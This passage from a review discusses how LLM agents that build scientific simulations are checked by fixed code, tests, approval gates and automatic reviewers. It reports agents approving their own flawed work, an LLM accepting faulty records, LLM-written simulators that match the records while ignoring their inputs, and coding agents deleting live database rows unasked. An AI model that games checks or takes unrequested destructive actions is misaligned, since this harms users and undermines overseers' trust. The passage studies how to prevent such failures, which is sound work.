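In three runs of each of six benchmark problems, 16 of the 18 results were within 10% of the published value. The agent made 134 repairs, and 117 of them fixed a fault within the step that caused it. Eight faults got past their own step's checks and into the real model. In four cases, the check was too lenient, although the same check worked in other runs of the same problem. This can happen because the agent itself judges whether the copy meets the contract. Two other faults came from steps that were sound individually but conflicted with each other.

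The agent later repaired seven of the eight faults. Its attempt to repair the remaining one, a mismatch in units, damaged the model and ended the run without a result. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. Neither of the two checks caught this error, and neither did the stand-in engineer.

For the epidemic model, a contract could require the new transmission rate to be 70% of the old one. A value of 0.09 would fail, since it is 30% of the old rate of 0.3. But the agent also drafts the contract. If it had already misread the request, the contract would require 30%, and 0.09 would pass. The engineer has the best chance of preventing this when approving the plan.

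### Checks on the finished run

In CFD Forge, ordinary code decides whether to accept a result, and the LLM can't overrule it. For each type of gas flow, the developers set fixed numerical checks, such as whether the solver finished, whether pressures stayed positive and whether the simulation accounts for all the mass. The LLM reads the evidence and proposes an action from a closed list, such as accepting the result, running for longer or refining the mesh, but the code can refuse the proposal.

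In one nozzle simulation, the flow leaving the nozzle was within 0.7% of the theoretical values after a millisecond, so the run looked finished, but three of the 20 checks failed because the flow had not settled. The LLM proposed continuing the run, the code accepted the proposal, and the result passed the checks at six milliseconds.

Oza and colleagues then altered the record of an accepted run in 18 ways, for example by marking the solver as unfinished, and asked an LLM for a verdict. Without the check results, the LLM had evidence of the fault in 13 of the altered records, but it accepted 12 of those every time. When the checks decided the verdict, CFD Forge accepted none. A fixed rule with no LLM did equally well, so the LLM added nothing to the verdict. The test used a small, fast LLM, and a stronger one might do much better without the checks. The LLM also had different instructions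 in the two set-ups.

Fixed checks can also be incomplete or wrong. In one session, the user wanted to know whether the result depended on the mesh. The LLM refined the mesh, both versions passed their checks, and it proposed accepting the result. The code returned "inconclusive" because nobody had set a limit on how much the result could change between meshes. In another session, the code classified a routine start-up message as a fatal error, and the LLM, which had instructions to trust the checks, abandoned a simulation that was running normally. Unlike a tired person's one-off mistake, this error could recur on every run until someone corrected the code.

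### Checks on the response to a change

A model can reproduce the past and still wrongly predict the effect of a change. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. An LLM wrote a simulator that ignored the recorded durations and always used one day, yet matched the records perfectly. When the simulator was used to predict what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, its answer was a full day late.

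The epidemic model could have the same fault. Suppose an agent has typed 0.3 directly into the infection equation, so the "transmission rate" setting no longer does anything. The model still reproduces last winter's epidemic. When the user approves changing the setting from 0.3 to 0.21, the diff is correct, but the model still predicts that about 94% of the city will catch the disease. The user can't see from the diff that the setting has no effect, but software can detect this by changing the setting and checking whether the results change.

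Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built a library called Vouch that runs tests of this kind. For example, it makes a similar change elsewhere in the simulation and checks that the outcome moves, and that nothing moves before the changed input is first used. They tried it on 62 simulators written by two Claude models, with 7,056 pairs of simulator and question:

| Check before releasing an answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers released |
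|---|---|---|
| The generating system's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Simulator must reproduce the records exactly | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Vouch also withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. Nearly all of its advantage over the second check came from one of the three systems that generated the simulators, so the benefit may be small with other systems. When the researchers changed the rules of the process by adding one worker, every simulator failed to reproduce the new records and Vouch released no answers. That was cautious, since nearly half of the simulators' answers were wrong, but it also kept the correct answers from the user.

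These tests would not catch the misread edit, because a sound model responds correctly to 0.09 as well.

### Limits instead of approvals

A designer can restrict what the agent may propose instead of checking each proposal. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to calibrate a simulation of anal cancer by adjusting uncertain parameters to make the results match known data. The LLM could only suggest values for ten parameters, the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion heals in each age group. It could not run the simulation or change the code or the constraints. Separate software checked each suggestion against the declared limits, ran the simulation and returned the errors for each age group.

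No person had to approve individual suggestions, and a poor suggestion wasted only one run. The LLM needed 16 simulation runs, compared with 110 for a modern conventional optimiser. The LLM was slow, so its search took four to seven times as long on the researchers' computers, but this would matter less for a simulation that takes minutes or hours.

With limits only on individual parameters, the simulation matched the recorded cancer rates closely, but the healing probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which made no clinical sense. The researchers prevented this with a rule based on medical knowledge, that the probability must not rise with age. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of a simulated chemical plant, similarly warns that a command can stay within its permitted range and still make the process worse. It treats this as a separate problem from whether the plant's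 software will accept the command.

Calibration suits this approach because the data provide a target, but LLMs don't always come close to it. In *HydroAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs calibrate a model of river flow. Only one matched the human expert, and only at one of four measuring stations. Those LLMs date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

### Evidence from flagged coding sessions

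Anthropic has also compared manual and automatic approval in real coding work. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

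These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, because the sample contained only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Automatic review was also optional at the time, so the people who used it may have had different tasks or habits from those who didn't. The result is consistent with the tester experiment, but it doesn't prove that switching to automatic review would cut serious harm by more than half.

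The severity scale also fits scientific models badly. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Changing 0.3 to 0.09 would probably score close to 0, no matter what an official later did because of the graph. Anthropic designed its reviewer mainly to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the misread edit is none of these.

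Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its apps for individuals and teams. Anthropic advises keeping human review for high-stakes production changes, and this advice also suits changes to a simulation model that informs public-health policy.

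### Choices that depend on the purpose

Many modellers want to keep expert judgement because a model is only right or wrong for a particular use. Giabbanelli, Beverley and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Over-Reliance to Smart Integration* that people develop models to answer particular questions, so two simulations of the same thing can reasonably differ in scope and structure. They recommend using LLMs to translate people's requests into input for specialised tools, including ones that check logic and structure, so that people can concentrate on the problem itself.

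Frochte and Schmidt describe two linked machine parts that move as one, though only one has friction. The simulated motion is the same whichever part the modeller assigns the friction to, so checking it against the measured motion can't show which assignment is correct. But if an engineer later redesigns one of the parts, the two versions of the model can give different predictions.

Flood forecasting also depends on local knowledge. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes an LLM-based forecasting workflow that includes human review. To use it on another river, forecasters would have to adapt its data, model and warning thresholds, as well as the reasoning rules it takes from local experts.

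Software can still check a change against a purpose that someone has written down. *MarkovSim*'s stand-in engineer could correct the intended model because it had the problem statement. A second LLM given the instruction "cut contacts by 30%" could likewise detect that 0.09 is a 70% cut. But if the user never mentioned that the cut should start when schools close on day 30, the LLM could not detect a wrong start date.

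In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), an agent writes its scientific argument as a formal proof, and a proof-checking program called Lean verifies every step. A scientist then decides whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the conclusion answers the question. One task was to predict when a cup of coffee at 90 °C would cool to 60 °C. Lean can confirm that the answer follows from the assumed cup, room temperature and law of heat loss, but it cannot confirm that these assumptions match the real cup.

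In four small tasks, the scientist typically read about 30 lines while Lean checked about 300. Unlike JutulGPT's log of assumptions, which omitted the compressible fluid, Lean rejects a proof that depends on an unstated assumption. However, the scientist has to read Lean code, and the study did not measure how often scientists would notice a bad assumption. Applying the method to a large simulator would also require expressing its equations and defaults in Lean, a much bigger job.

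In the epidemic model, the choices divide roughly as follows:

| Choice | What software can settle | What depends on the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate | Whether the new rate is 70% of the old one | Whether a 30% cut in contacts is the right scenario |
| Start of the cut | Whether results before that day stay the same | Which day the measure begins |
| City boundary | Whether the total population stays constant | Whether the model can ignore commuters |
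| Fit to past cases | How far the simulation is from the recorded numbers | Which records to match, and how closely |
| Time step | How much the results change with a shorter step | How much change is acceptable |

An approval gate could run the checks in the middle column first, send any failures back to the agent, and ask the user only about the last column. For the time step, the software would report that one-day steps barely change the final size of the epidemic but lower the number infected on day 60 by more than a quarter. An official who wants to know the final size could accept one-day steps, but a hospital planning its beds for day 60 should ask for shorter ones.
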